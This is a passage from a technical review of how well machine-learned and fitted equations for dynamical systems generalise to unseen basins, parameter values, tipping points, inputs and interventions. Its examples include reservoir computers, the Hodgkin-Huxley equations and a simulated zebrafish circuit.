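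The Duffing equation suggests a reason. A ball released at rest from $x = 7$ rolls through the right-hand valley, crosses the hill and comes to rest in the left-hand valley. Its starting state belongs to the left basin, yet its trajectory shows how the force varies across the right-hand valley. When starting values are limited to 4, only balls that start with the fastest leftward motion make this crossing. Data from one basin can therefore cover the same range of positions as the held-out basin. The two basins also wind around each other, so wide-ranging data from one surround much of the other, and many predictions for the held-out basin would be interpolation by Rowan's definition. A harder test would also exclude from training every trajectory that passes through the held-out basin's valley.

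The same study also tested a larger reservoir, with 2,500 nodes, on the magnetic pendulum. It was trained on 100 trajectories from one basin and given 100 observations to start each prediction. The model predicted the correct magnet for about 67 percent of the starts. Picking the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of those observations, a fairer baseline than random guessing, was correct for 47 percent. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at an attractor that does not exist.

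However, the model did not reproduce all three attractors. In one of the unseen basins, it predicted that the bob would keep moving in a small loop near the magnet instead of coming to rest. Norton and colleagues counted this as correct because the loop stayed within 0.25 of the magnet. The prediction would fail under the topological error, because a closed loop has a Lyapunov exponent of zero and a resting point has only negative ones.

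The theorem still holds, because it concerns all models that fit the data, not just the one a particular method selects. Norton and colleagues accept that data from one region do not determine the vector field elsewhere, so choosing a model requires some further preference. They suggest that penalised regression favours simple solutions and that simple solutions are often right, but they have no theory of when this works. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's structural assumptions, mainly to predict behaviour beyond tipping points.

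The Duffing result weakens the practical claim that black-box models cannot predict the dynamics in an unseen basin. It also makes a successful basin test weaker evidence for an equation, because a 75-node reservoir computer trained on wide-ranging data from the left basin can predict the right basin without being given the cubic term.

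## Changing the parameters

Researchers often need to predict how a system will behave at a parameter value that nobody has recorded. As with the pendulums of different lengths, the equation must specify which coefficients depend on the parameter, and how. Recordings made at a single parameter value contain no information about this dependence, however precise they are.

### Where the parameter enters

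Consider two equations with a parameter $\mu$:

$$\text{(d)}\quad \dot x = \mu x - x^3 \qquad\qquad \text{(e)}\quad \dot x = x - \frac{x^3}{\mu}$$

At $\mu = 1$, both equations reduce to the double well from the previous section, $\dot x = x - x^3$. A perfect fit at this value gives the coefficients 1 and $-1$ but does not show which one changes with $\mu$.

Both equations are at rest when $x = 0$ or $x^2 = \mu$, so for every positive $\mu$ they have the same stable resting states, $\pm\sqrt{\mu}$. Both equations therefore pass a test that compares only where the state settles, but they differ in how fast it settles. A small disturbance from either stable state decays at a rate equal to minus the slope of the right-hand side. The slope is $\mu - 3x^2$ in (d) and $1 - 3x^2/\mu$ in (e), so at $x^2 = \mu$ the rates are $2\mu$ and 2. At $\mu = 4$, a disturbance halves in about 0.09 units of time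 under (d) and 0.35 under (e).

Equation (e) is (d) with its right-hand side divided by $\mu$. Dividing by a positive $\mu$ changes only the speed of the motion, but dividing by a negative $\mu$ also reverses its direction. At $\mu = -1$, (d) becomes $\dot x = -x - x^3$, and the state settles to zero from every starting point. Equation (e) becomes $\dot x = x + x^3$, and the state grows to infinity. Starting from 0.1, it reaches infinity after about 2.3 units of time.

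Recordings at a second parameter value would distinguish the two equations, provided they include the approach to rest. At $\mu = 0.5$, for example, disturbances decay at rate 1 under (d) and rate 2 under (e). Two parameter values are not enough to rule out every alternative, however. Replacing $\mu$ in (d) with $(\mu^2+2)/3$ changes nothing at $\mu = 1$ or $\mu = 2$, but at $\mu = -1$ it makes the stable resting states $\pm 1$ instead of zero. Recordings at a third value would rule out this replacement, but a more complicated function of $\mu$ can match any finite number of values. The researcher therefore has to assume a simple dependence, such as proportionality, and test it at a value far from the others.

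*Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) tests models both on held-out values scattered among the training values, which doesn't require extrapolation, and on a block of held-out values at one end of the range, which does.

### Forecasting across a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small change in a parameter moves the system into a different regime. Trede and colleagues asked why networks trained on one side of a tipping point usually mispredict the other side. They studied models that learn a whole family of systems at once, where the systems differ only in a parameter. The weights for system $j$ are

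$$\theta^{(j)} = \theta_c + l^{(j)}\theta_v$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_v$ are the same for all systems and $l^{(j)}$ is a number, called a feature, that training infers for each one. Earlier work had found that the feature often follows the true parameter, even though nobody gives the network its value. Extrapolating should then be easy, but in practice the models needed further training on data from the new regime. Trede and colleagues trace this to three shortcomings.

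One problem is that the feature changes almost every weight, whereas a physical parameter usually affects few terms. In the Lorenz system, $\rho$ appears in only one equation, where it multiplies $x$. The network's extra dependence on the parameter can be too small to notice during training, but its effect grows in proportion to the parameter and can eventually produce a bifurcation that the real system lacks. The remedy is to penalise the weights in $\theta_v$ and restrict them to a few independent patterns.

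Another problem is that a single feature controls both where the resting states lie and how fast the system moves near them. These can change differently, as in (e), where the resting states move with $\mu$ but the relaxation rate stays at 2. Trede and colleagues prove that if the local rates of a one-feature model grow in proportion to the parameter, its resting state can move only logarithmically or must level off, depending on the network type. They therefore split the feature in two. One part adjusts the weights that affect the vector field's partial derivatives, and the other adjusts only constants that shift the field.

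The remaining shortcoming affects networks that predict in discrete time steps. Take the decay $\dot x = -px$ with a step of 0.1. Each step multiplies the state by $e^{-0.1p}$, which is a curved function of $p$, but the model's weights can change only linearly with $p$. The best linear approximation near $p = 0$ is $1 - 0.1p$. At $p = 1$ it gives 0.900 instead of 0.905, but at $p = 20$ it gives $-1$ instead of 0.135, so the predicted state flips sign at every step and never decays. Trede and colleagues have no remedy, but they derive a formula for how far the parameter can move before the missing squared term exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the decay example, that term is $(0.1p)^2/2$, which reaches 0.01 at about $p = 1.4$. Neural ODEs avoid the problem because they learn the rate of change.

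The experiments used two systems:

| | Lorenz | Selkov (a chemical oscillator) |
|---|---|---|
| Training values | 16 values of $\rho$ from 5 to 22.5 | 15 values of $b$ from 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Behaviour in training | Settles at one of two points | Settles at one point |
| Test values | 30 values of $\rho$ from 22.5 to 35 | 15 values of $b$ from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| New behaviour in the test | Chaos above about 24 | A limit cycle, then rest again |

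The researchers trained ten models of each type and compared the highs and lows of the predicted and true motion. On the Lorenz system, neural ODEs without the penalty failed at the transition to chaos, while those with it stayed close to the true behaviour well beyond the training range. A discrete-time network with the penalty reproduced the chaotic attractor at $\rho = 29$, while the same network without it settled to a fixed point. On the Selkov system, models with the split feature predicted both the start of the limit cycle and the later return to rest. The ordinary model with two unrestricted features did not predict both.

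Neither remedy alone was enough for both systems. On Selkov, splitting the feature produced the improvement, and adding the penalty did not consistently reduce the error further. On Lorenz, the models still diverged with splitting alone, and using both remedies gave the lowest error.

Some of these forecasts are harder than others. The Selkov equations imply that the limit cycle exists between $b \approx 0.42$ and $b \approx 0.79$. The training range ends at 0.8, just above the first transition, so disturbances there die out very slowly. The return to rest at 0.42 is the more impressive prediction, because 0.42 is farther from the training range than that range is wide. In the Lorenz system, once $\rho$ exceeds about 13.9, trajectories can wander chaotically before they settle, so the training data may have contained temporary chaos.

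Trede and colleagues call their predictions zero-shot, meaning that the models receive no data from the new regime, though they do receive the new parameter value. After training, the researchers fit a curve to the features as a function of the known parameter and extend it to the test values. They choose among two power laws and a parabola by how well each predicts left-out training systems. This choice is like the one between $\mu$ and $(\mu^2+2)/3$, so the forecast depends on the curve as well as the network. The method also assumes that the parameter enters the equations in a single functional form and affects few terms, as it does in both test systems.

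### Writing the parameter into the model

Two papers from one group supply the parameter's role by hand. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, let it enter as a multiplier:

$$G(z;\theta) = \theta\,g(z) + h(z)$$

Here $G$ governs how the state $z$ changes, $\theta$ is the parameter, and the model learns $g$ and $h$ from data. For a new parameter value, the model multiplies the same $g$ by a different number. If $g$ and $h$ are correct over some region of states, the prediction is correct there for every $\theta$.

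They tested this on simulated shallow water, on charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, and on charged particles in a two-dimensional electromagnetic grid. One control model kept most of the imposed structure but received the parameter through a black box, and another had no imposed structure. All the models had roughly 8,000 to 12,000 adjustable numbers. In the table, an error of 1 equals the variance of the true motion.

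| Change of parameter | Multiplier supplied | Black-box parameter | No imposed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity from 1.0 to 1.5, water (error) | $6.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.06 | 2,500 |
| Charge from $+1$ to $-1$, cavity (successful runs) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Charge from $+1$ to $-1$, grid (successful runs) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Reversing the charge should make the particles circle the other way. All orbits in training turned in one direction, and the controls mostly continued to predict that direction in the cavity.

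Much of the impressive gravity result was built into the water model. Training used gravity 1.0 only. At $\theta = 1$, the data determine the sum $g + h$ but not how it divides between $g$ and $h$. In the double well, for example, $\mu x - x^3$ and $\mu(x - x^3)$ both have the multiplier form and agree at $\mu = 1$. The water model avoids this ambiguity because its designers specified that gravity multiplies the potential energy and not the kinetic energy. The black-box control lacked such information and was trained at only one gravity value, so its failure was almost inevitable.

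Wang, Priye and colleagues state which parts of the model they supply and which they learn from data. Besides the multiplier, they supply the rule that turns energy into motion, the place where energy can leave the system and the way outside forces act. They learn the energy function, the strength of dissipation and the material properties from the data. Because they supply part of the model themselves, they do not present the method as unsupervised discovery of laws.

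The multiplier also can't correct errors in what the model has learned. In the cavity, a model trained at charge 1 had an error of 0.45 at charge 2 after 1,000 steps. Adding training data at charge 1.5 left the error at 0.45, and a model trained directly at charge 2 did only slightly better. The limit was therefore the accuracy of the learned functions on the states the particles visited, rather than the distance from the training charge.

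The researchers then changed parameters for which they had supplied no multiplier. One was the exponent $\gamma$ in a pressure law $h^\gamma$, where $h$ is the water's height. A model trained at $\gamma = 2$ had errors of 0.75 at $\gamma = 1.7$ and 0.27 at $\gamma = 2.3$, about a billion times its error in training conditions. Changing the width of the particles increased the error 111-fold in the cavity and sevenfold on the grid, where the researchers had set tenfold as the threshold for a clear failure. In all three cases, a control given the missing physics succeeded, so the model class could represent the new behaviour. The paper calls these failures "refusals", though the model outputs a wrong trajectory rather than declining to answer. A user without the true trajectory would get no warning.

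### A multiplier in the wrong place

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained models of three bodies under gravity only on attraction, with a positive coupling $G$, then tested them on repulsion at $G = -0.5$, $-1$ and $-1.5$. In the factored model, the force is $G$ times a learned function of the positions, so reversing the sign of $G$ must reverse the force. This model followed the repulsive motion at every test value, with errors of 0.03 to 0.18. A model with the same energy-conserving structure but a black-box coupling stayed closer to the attractive motion each time, with errors near 2.7. The black-box model's error rose from 0.76 with 32 training trajectories to 2.67 with 512, because all of the added trajectories showed attraction.

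How badly the control fails depends on how it receives the parameter. In a simpler experiment with coupled oscillators, the factored model had an error of 0.0035 at the unseen coupling. A flexible network had an error of about 0.07 when it received the coupling as a plain number, and near 1 when it received the coupling through features tuned to positive values. The factored model's error was therefore about 20 times smaller than the better control's and nearly 300 times smaller than the worse control's.

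The most useful experiment for anyone testing an equation used a model with the wrong multiplier. The true force was proportional to $G^2$, so its direction did not depend on the sign of $G$, but the model assumed it was proportional to $G$. No in-distribution score would have revealed the mistake, because the model fitted the training data about as well as the correct model did, with an error of 0.014 against 0.010. At negative $G$, it wrongly predicted that the force would reverse direction, and its error was 0.343 against the correct model's 0.022.

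Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested how to choose among four candidate forms of the dependence, including $G$ and $|G|$, which are identical for positive couplings. A single query at $G = -1$ singled out one form every time, while further queries at positive couplings did so only half the time.

### Black boxes that anticipate tipping points

A network can also receive the parameter as an ordinary input, without a rule for how it affects the system. Thapar and Gupta (2026), in *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data*, did this for the potential energy of the Hénon-Heiles system, a particle in a plane whose motion depends on two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They trained networks at 16 pairs of values between 0.2 and 0.8. Within that range, the average energy error on noise-free data was about 0.19 percent, including at pairs not used in training. The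 networks performed much worse outside that range.

They then used a trained network to generate trajectories for SINDy, which recovered the exact equations of motion with accurate estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One of the terms is $-2\alpha q_1 q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the particle's coordinates. A researcher who repeats the fit at several values of $\alpha$ can see that the coefficient of $q_1 q_2$ is proportional to $\alpha$, and can then use the equation at values where the network is unreliable.

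Black boxes can sometimes succeed outside the training range, though. In *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020) added an input channel for the parameter to a reservoir computer. They trained it on runs at several known parameter values, then set the channel to a new value and let the reservoir computer run on its own predictions. They applied this method to systems with transient chaos, where irregular motion continues for a while and then collapses. According to *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024), such models can be trained only on parameter values before a critical transition and still correctly predict the value at which it occurs and reproduce the dynamics near it.

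Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, studied systems whose conditions drift over time. They trained a predictor on a trajectory from before the tipping point, and it predicted both the transition and motion in regions of state space that the training trajectory had rarely or never visited. They expect this to work mainly when the underlying bifurcation has no hysteresis. With hysteresis, the system jumps to a distant attractor, and restoring the parameter to just below the critical value does not bring it back. Data from before the jump may contain little information about the new attractor.

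A tipping point can be predictable without the right formula because the change leading up to it is often gradual. Suppose (d) is true, and a flexible model trained between $\mu = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$ learns the coefficient of $x$ as

$$a(\mu) = \mu + 0.01(\mu - 0.5)(\mu - 1)$$

Within the training range, the model's coefficient differs from $\mu$ by less than 0.001. The two resting states merge where the coefficient reaches zero. The model places this point at $\mu = -0.005$ instead of 0, so it predicts the qualitative change almost exactly despite having the wrong dependence on $\mu$. At $\mu = -10$, its coefficient is about 12 percent too small in magnitude. At $\mu = -100$, the coefficient is positive, so the model predicts two stable states away from zero where the true system has none.

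*Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reservoir computers. Its method reproduced a bifurcation beyond the training values. As in (d), one resting state loses stability and two stable ones appear. On the Lorenz system, the predictions became less accurate as the parameter moved farther from the training values.

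The same paper suggests an explanation based on the identity theorem, by which two analytic functions that agree throughout an interval also agree as far as both can be continued analytically along the line beyond it. If the true system and the model both depended analytically on the parameter and matched exactly over a range of values, they would also match beyond that range. Because real training data come from a limited number of values and the match is never exact, the paper calls the theorem's relevance to its experiments conjectural.

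As with unseen basins, predicting a bifurcation absent from the data does not prove that an equation has captured the mechanism, because a reservoir computer can predict one too. One could fairly say that the reservoir computer has learned the mechanism in an unreadable form, to the extent that it gives the right rate of change for every state and parameter value tested. A successful prediction is then evidence that the vector field is approximately right at those values, but much weaker evidence that the equation's individual terms are right, because a different expression can give nearly the same field.

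A test of an equation's terms must use parameter values where a good approximation would no longer be accurate enough, and it should measure relaxation rates as well as the type of attractor. A parameter-aware reservoir computer trained on the same data can serve as the black-box comparison.

### Choosing equations that stay the same across experiments

Data from several parameter values can also help choose an equation. *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems* (Pfister, Bauer and Peters, 2018) introduced CausalKinetiX, a method for systems such as networks of chemical reactions. It takes noisy recordings from experiments run under different conditions and looks for a model that holds under all those conditions, rather than the one that predicts best on average.

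Suppose substance $Y$ forms from substance $X$ and breaks down according to $\dot Y = 2X - Y$. A third substance, $Z$, does not affect $Y$ but normally stays at half the level of $X$, so the equation $\dot Y = 4Z - Y$ fits just as well. In another experiment, an added enzyme keeps $Z$ at a quarter of the level of $X$. The equation with $X$ still fits with a coefficient of 2, but the coefficient of $Z$ has to change from 4 to 8. Both equations fit perfectly if the researcher refits them to each experiment separately, but only the equation with $X$ keeps the same coefficients.

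The same comparison can show where a parameter enters. If (d) is the true system, separate fits at $\mu = 0.5$, 1 and 2 give coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 for $x$, while the coefficient of $x^3$ stays at $-1$. If (e) is true, the coefficient of $x$ stays at 1 and that of $x^3$ changes from $-2$ to $-1$ to $-0.5$. The researcher can see which coefficient changes between experiments without knowing $\mu$, but predicting a new experiment still requires a rule relating that coefficient to something measurable.

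Pfister and colleagues report significant improvements on simulated and real data over methods that select only for predictive performance, especially outside the sample used for fitting. The method assumes that an invariant model exists, and it needs experiments that differ in ways that affect the rival equations differently. If $Z$ had stayed at half the level of $X$ in every experiment, both equations would have looked equally stable. The chosen equation still has to predict a further experiment that was not used to choose it.

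## Applying new inputs and interventions

Unlike a parameter, an input can change during a run, so an equation has to correctly predict the effects of both the input's strength and its timing. A researcher can also intervene on the state, for example by holding one variable at a chosen value, which can put a system into states it never reaches on its own.

A single artificial neuron shows how an equation can fail when the inputs change. Its activity $x$ responds to an input $u$ according to

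$$\dot x = -x + \tanh(0.5x + u)$$

$\tanh(s)$ is almost equal to $s$ when $s$ is small, so the linear equation $\dot x = -0.5x + u$ fits recordings made with weak inputs almost perfectly. With a steady input of 0.1, the neuron rests at 0.195 and the linear equation predicts 0.200. With a steady input of 2, the neuron rests at 0.986, but the linear equation predicts 4.

The linear equation also mispredicts how fast the neuron recovers from a small disturbance. At rest, the disturbance decays at the rate $1 - 0.5(1-x^2)$, which is 0.5 without input and 0.99 at $u = 2$, but the linear equation predicts 0.5 in both cases. For an input that switches rapidly between 0 and 4, the linear equation predicts an average activity of 4, the same as for a steady input of 2, because the two inputs have the same average. The neuron's average activity under the switching input is only about 0.66, because its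 activity cannot exceed 1 even when the input is 4.

### Inputs that leave a trace

Some systems also depend on past inputs. A steel frame that an earthquake bends far enough doesn't spring back completely, an effect called hysteresis. Yang, Liu and Lai (2025), in *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems*, use the Bouc-Wen model as their main example:

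$$m\ddot x + c\dot x + kx + \alpha z = u, \qquad \dot z = \dot x\,\big[A - |z|^n\big(\gamma + \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot x z)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the displacement, $u$ is the external force and $z$ is an unmeasured memory variable. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for positive numbers and $-1$ for negative ones.

With $A = 1$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ and $n = 2$, the equation for $z$ reduces to $\dot z = (1 - z^2)\dot x$ while the frame moves in one direction from rest, so $z = \tanh x$. At a displacement of 0.1, $z$ is 0.0997 and the frame behaves like a spring with stiffness $k + \alpha$. An equation fitted to such small movements would have no memory term. If a stronger force moves the frame to $x = 2$ and then back to zero, $z$ ends at about $-0.78$, which leaves a force of $-0.78\alpha$ where the spring equation predicts zero.

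Yang and colleagues treat the value of $z$ at every moment as an adjustable number, fit these values together with the motion, and then use symbolic regression to find the equations. They report that this recovers both governing equations even when their forms are unknown. But they warn that the recovered terms can depend on how strong the forces in the training data were, and that researchers must check how well an equation generalises to other types, strengths and frequencies of force.

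### From clamped currents to the nerve impulse

The best-known case of an equation that passed a test under new conditions comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the giant axon of the squid. They used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage across the nerve's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to do so. They summarised the currents in these equations:

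$$C\dot V = u - \bar g_{Na}m^3h(V - E_{Na}) - \bar g_K n^4(V - E_K) - \bar g_L(V - E_L)$$

$$\dot x = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}, \qquad x \in \{n, m, h\}$$

The applied current is $u$, and the three terms after it are currents of sodium, potassium and other ions. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$, now called gates, lie between 0 and 1 and control how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley could not observe the gates and inferred them from the shapes of the currents.

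Clamping the voltage simplifies the fitting because it keeps the target $x_\infty$ and the time constant $\tau_x$ fixed, so each gate approaches its target exponentially. In an unclamped nerve, the voltage changes the gates, the gates change the currents, and the currents change the voltage. This feedback produces the nerve impulse, or action potential, and is absent from the clamp recordings.

Hodgkin and Huxley computed a realistic action potential from equations they had fitted to currents recorded at clamped voltages. After adding the electrical resistance along the axon, they also computed that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, about 11 percent below the 21.2 measured in the same axon. A curve that only summarised the clamp currents could not have predicted a speed. The test supported the equations as a whole, but it couldn't show that the variables $n$, $m$ and $h$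 corresponded to physical parts of the membrane.

### Retracing the discovery with neural networks

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked whether machine learning could recover the gates and their equations from current and voltage alone. They simulated 2,600 recordings from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations with fixed constants. Some used voltage clamp, and others used current clamp, in which the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage. They kept the gates hidden until they had trained and selected the models.

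Their main model receives 15 milliseconds of recording and predicts the next 20. An encoder network turns the recording into $K$ hidden variables $z_k$ between 0 and 1, each of which then relaxes towards a voltage-dependent target at a voltage-dependent speed. The model computes the current as

$$\hat I = \sum_b g_b \prod_k z_k^{p_{bk}}(V - E_b) + g_L(V - E_L)$$

Training adjusts the conductances $g$, the powers $p$, the voltages $E$, and the networks that supply the targets and speeds. With three hidden variables and two branches $b$, this form can reproduce the Hodgkin-Huxley equations almost exactly, using one branch for $m^3h$ and the other for $n^4$. Much of the answer's structure is therefore built into the model, and if training fails to find the mechanism, it is not because the form excludes it.

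Zang and colleagues also searched for voltage commands that would reveal more about the hidden variables. They shifted each hidden variable of two trained models by 0.001 and computed the effect on the predicted response to each of 60 candidate commands. If $J$ is the matrix of these sensitivities over $T$ time steps, the smallest eigenvalue $s$ of $J^\top J/T$ measures the response to the combination of hidden variables that is hardest to detect. They ranked the commands by

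$$\log_{10}\min(s_1, s_2) + 0.25\,d$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong to the two models and $d$ is the disagreement between their predictions. The three commands they selected had eigenvalues of 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 for ordinary voltage steps, so the gain was modest. The search never used the true gates.

The researchers then applied four tests to each finished model:

1. Predict the response to a new command without seeing further measurements.
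2. Decode the gates on held-out recordings from familiar types of command, using a regression from the hidden variables and the voltage to $n$, $m$ and $h$.
3. Decode the gates under unfamiliar types of command, such as voltage ramps and sums of sine waves, without refitting the regression.
4. Compare the rates of change of the decoded gates with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

The table shows the results of the first and third tests. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

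| Hidden variables | Prediction error | Correct number of action potentials | Gate $R^2$, new commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 27% | – |
| 2 | 0.552 | 27% | – |
| 3 | 0.455 | 32% | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 37% | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 49% | 0.806 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 52% | 0.841 |

With three hidden variables, the prediction error varied by only 0.0004 across five training runs. The $R^2$ for the gates was 0.995 on familiar commands but only 0.378 on new ones. Adding hidden variables improved the score on new commands, although the true system has only three gates. In 13 of the 15 models with four to six hidden variables, three directions still accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation, so the improvement doesn't indicate that the models found additional gates.

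The high score on familiar commands doesn't by itself show that the model represents the three gates separately. In one training run, a model with only one hidden variable had an average gate $R^2$ of 0.937. The gates tend to change together in familiar recordings, and the regression also receives the voltage, so it can estimate gates that the model doesn't represent separately. New commands break some of these correlations.

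The models also predicted action potentials poorly. Even the best model predicted the correct number of them in only about half the test windows, whereas the true equations, started from the true state, would do so every time. The fourth test is most informative under voltage clamp, where the prediction error was much lower, about 0.15.

### Accurate gates with the wrong dynamics

To run the fourth test, Zang and colleagues wrote the decoded gates as $\hat x = r(z, V)$ and obtained their rate of change from the chain rule:

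$$\hat F = \frac{\partial r}{\partial z}\dot z + \frac{\partial r}{\partial V}\dot V$$

They compared $\hat F$ with the true rate at 39,616 points where the clamp held the voltage constant. For the fast gate $m$, the results were:

| Hidden variables | $R^2$ of $m$, from voltage alone | $R^2$ of $m$, with hidden variables | $R^2$ of the rate of change of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
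| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The decoded value of $m$ was almost perfect, but its rate of change was mostly wrong. To see how this can happen, let $f(x) = (x_\infty - x)/\tau$ be the true rate at a given voltage and $e = \hat x - x$ the error in the decoded gate. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat x)$ gives

$$\hat F - f(x) = \big[\hat F - f(\hat x)\big] + \big[f(\hat x) - f(x)\big]$$

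In the last bracket, $x_\infty$ cancels:

$$f(\hat x) - f(x) = \frac{(x_\infty - \hat x) - (x_\infty - x)}{\tau} = -\frac{e}{\tau}$$

The total error is therefore $[\hat F - f(\hat x)] - e/\tau$, where $e$ is the decoding error and $\tau$ is the gate's time constant. The bracketed term is the model's departure from the Hodgkin-Huxley law at the decoded state. A decoding error of 0.01 contributes 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds, but 0.1 per millisecond when it is 0.1 milliseconds. In the study, $m$ had time constants between 0.008 and 0.5 milliseconds.

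The two parts can also cancel. If a decoded gate is always 0.01 too high but changes at the same rate as the true gate, the bracket equals $0.01/\tau$ and the total error is zero. Similar decoding scores can therefore come with very different errors in the dynamics.

As an extreme case, suppose the regression ignores the hidden variables and estimates $m$ from the voltage, setting $\hat x = x_\infty(V)$. After a voltage step, the true gate approaches its new target with a time constant of, for example, 0.2 milliseconds. It covers 99 percent of the distance in 0.9 milliseconds, so if the step lasts 10 milliseconds, the decoded value is nearly right for 91 percent of the time. But the decoded gate jumps to the target at once and stays there, so its rate of change is zero during the only period when the true gate moves. The bracket is then zero, and the whole error comes from $-e/\tau$.

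Several results suggest that the trained models partly behaved this way. With three hidden variables, the $e/\tau$ part had a relative size of 0.678, compared with 0.213 for the bracket and 0.713 for the total error. At voltages where the time constant of $m$ was below about 0.16 milliseconds, the decoded rate was almost unrelated to the true one. When the voltage command jumped and the hidden variables were held fixed, the decoded $m$ typically jumped by 0.21 to 0.25, while the true $m$ changed by 0.027 in one time step.

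To check whether the regression or the test itself had caused the low scores, Zang and colleagues replaced the model's hidden variables with known mixtures of the true gates. The same procedure gave $R^2$ values of 0.995 for the rate of $m$ with a linear mixture and 0.970 with a nonlinear one, so the test can identify correct dynamics. It is less reliable for the slower gates, where the nonlinear mixture gave 0.747 for $n$ and 0.887 for $h$. The trained model with three hidden variables reached about 0.90 for $n$ and 0.74 for $h$, so its only clear failure is on $m$.

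Halving the time step in simulation and training raised the scores for the rate of $m$ only slightly, from 0.054 to 0.094 in the six-variable models. Fitting the regression to the rates as well as the gates reduced the errors in the rates but made the decoded gates less accurate, and no setting made both accurate.

Other types of network had the same problem. S4D, a sequence model that predicted the responses more accurately than the structured model, decoded $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.993 but its rate with only 0.406. Because S4D works in discrete steps, Zang and colleagues also compared its next decoded state with the exact Hodgkin-Huxley step from the same decoded state. The next state had an $R^2$ of at least 0.998 for every network, but only because a gate barely moves in a tenth of a millisecond. For the change in $m$ over the step, S4D scored 0.335 and the structured model 0.140, while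 a persistence forecast scored about zero. A test of an equation over short steps should therefore score the predicted change.

The wrong dynamics for $m$ may do little harm when the voltage changes slowly. Neuroscientists often simplify the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by assuming that $m$ is always at its target. The models may therefore still be useful approximations, even though they didn't recover the law for $m$. The error matters most just after a sudden change in voltage.

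Zang and colleagues also tested deep delay autoencoders, which find hidden variables from recent measurements and fit sparse equations to them, with and without the experimenter's command as an input. With three hidden variables, both versions decoded the gates about equally well under new commands, with $R^2$ values of 0.735 and 0.740. For the hidden variables' rates of change under voltage clamp, the version with the input had an $R^2$ of 0.628 and the other had $-0.124$. The equations without the input did well under new current-clamp commands, with an $R^2$ of 0.786, so testing only on current clamp would have missed the fault.

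### Setting single neurons in a simulated fish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a larger circuit whose equations are also known, in a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. Of the circuit's 36 units, 8 respond to visual motion, 24 combine the signals from those 8, and 4 control swimming and turning. The researchers trained models on three combinations of motion in the left and right eyes and held out a fourth.

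A language model wrote the models as computer programs and revised them repeatedly. Prediction error on the three familiar stimuli guided each search. In one search, the language model could write any program. In the other, the researchers told it how the three groups depend on one another and which connections exist from the 8 visual units to the next 24, but not how strong those connections are or whether they excite or inhibit.

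The researchers measured three kinds of error. Prediction error is the average difference in activity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Connectivity error compares the model with the true circuit on how strongly each unit affects every other unit one step later. For the impulse-response error, the researchers set either all units to 1 or one unit to 1 and the others to 0, switched off the visual input, and compared the next 256 steps.

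| Error | Best unconstrained model | Best constrained model | Median of 50, unconstrained | Median of 50, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New stimulus | 0.140 | 0.0003 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse response, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

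The medians cover the 50 best-scoring models from each search. Lueckmann and colleagues emphasise the best unconstrained model, whose error increased about 2,800-fold on the new stimulus, but that model was unusually bad. The typical unconstrained model had an error of only 0.008, which many researchers would accept, yet its connectivity was almost as wrong. A single new stimulus is therefore not enough to test the mechanism, even when it differs clearly from the training stimuli.

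Setting units directly is a stricter test. In the true circuit, the 24 middle units depend only on the current activity of the visual units. The best unconstrained model predicted their activity largely from their own past, which works on recordings because the middle units' activity changes little from one step to the next. If a researcher sets a middle unit to 1 while the visual units are silent, the true unit loses that activity at the next step, but a model that relies on the unit's past can keep it active.

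The visual units have memory, which lasts longer when the fish is swimming. Without visual input, each step multiplies their activity by 0.99 at rest and 0.998 during a swim. After 256 steps, a unit that started at 1 has fallen to 0.08 at rest but only to 0.60 during a swim. The best constrained model closely followed both decays, while the best unconstrained model produced oscillations that the circuit doesn't have.

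The constrained search was considerably easier because its instructions stated that the middle units don't depend on their own past. This explains part of its low connectivity error. The search still had to find the signs and relative strengths of the connections, and it found them for the links from the visual to the middle units. It also helped that the data had no measurement noise and included every unit.

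The study also shows that leaving out an input can lead researchers to reject correct equations. When the researchers set the visual input to zero, the true equations predicted the recordings less accurately than a persistence forecast. The predicted activity decayed, while the fish's actual activity continued because the fish was still watching the stripes.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

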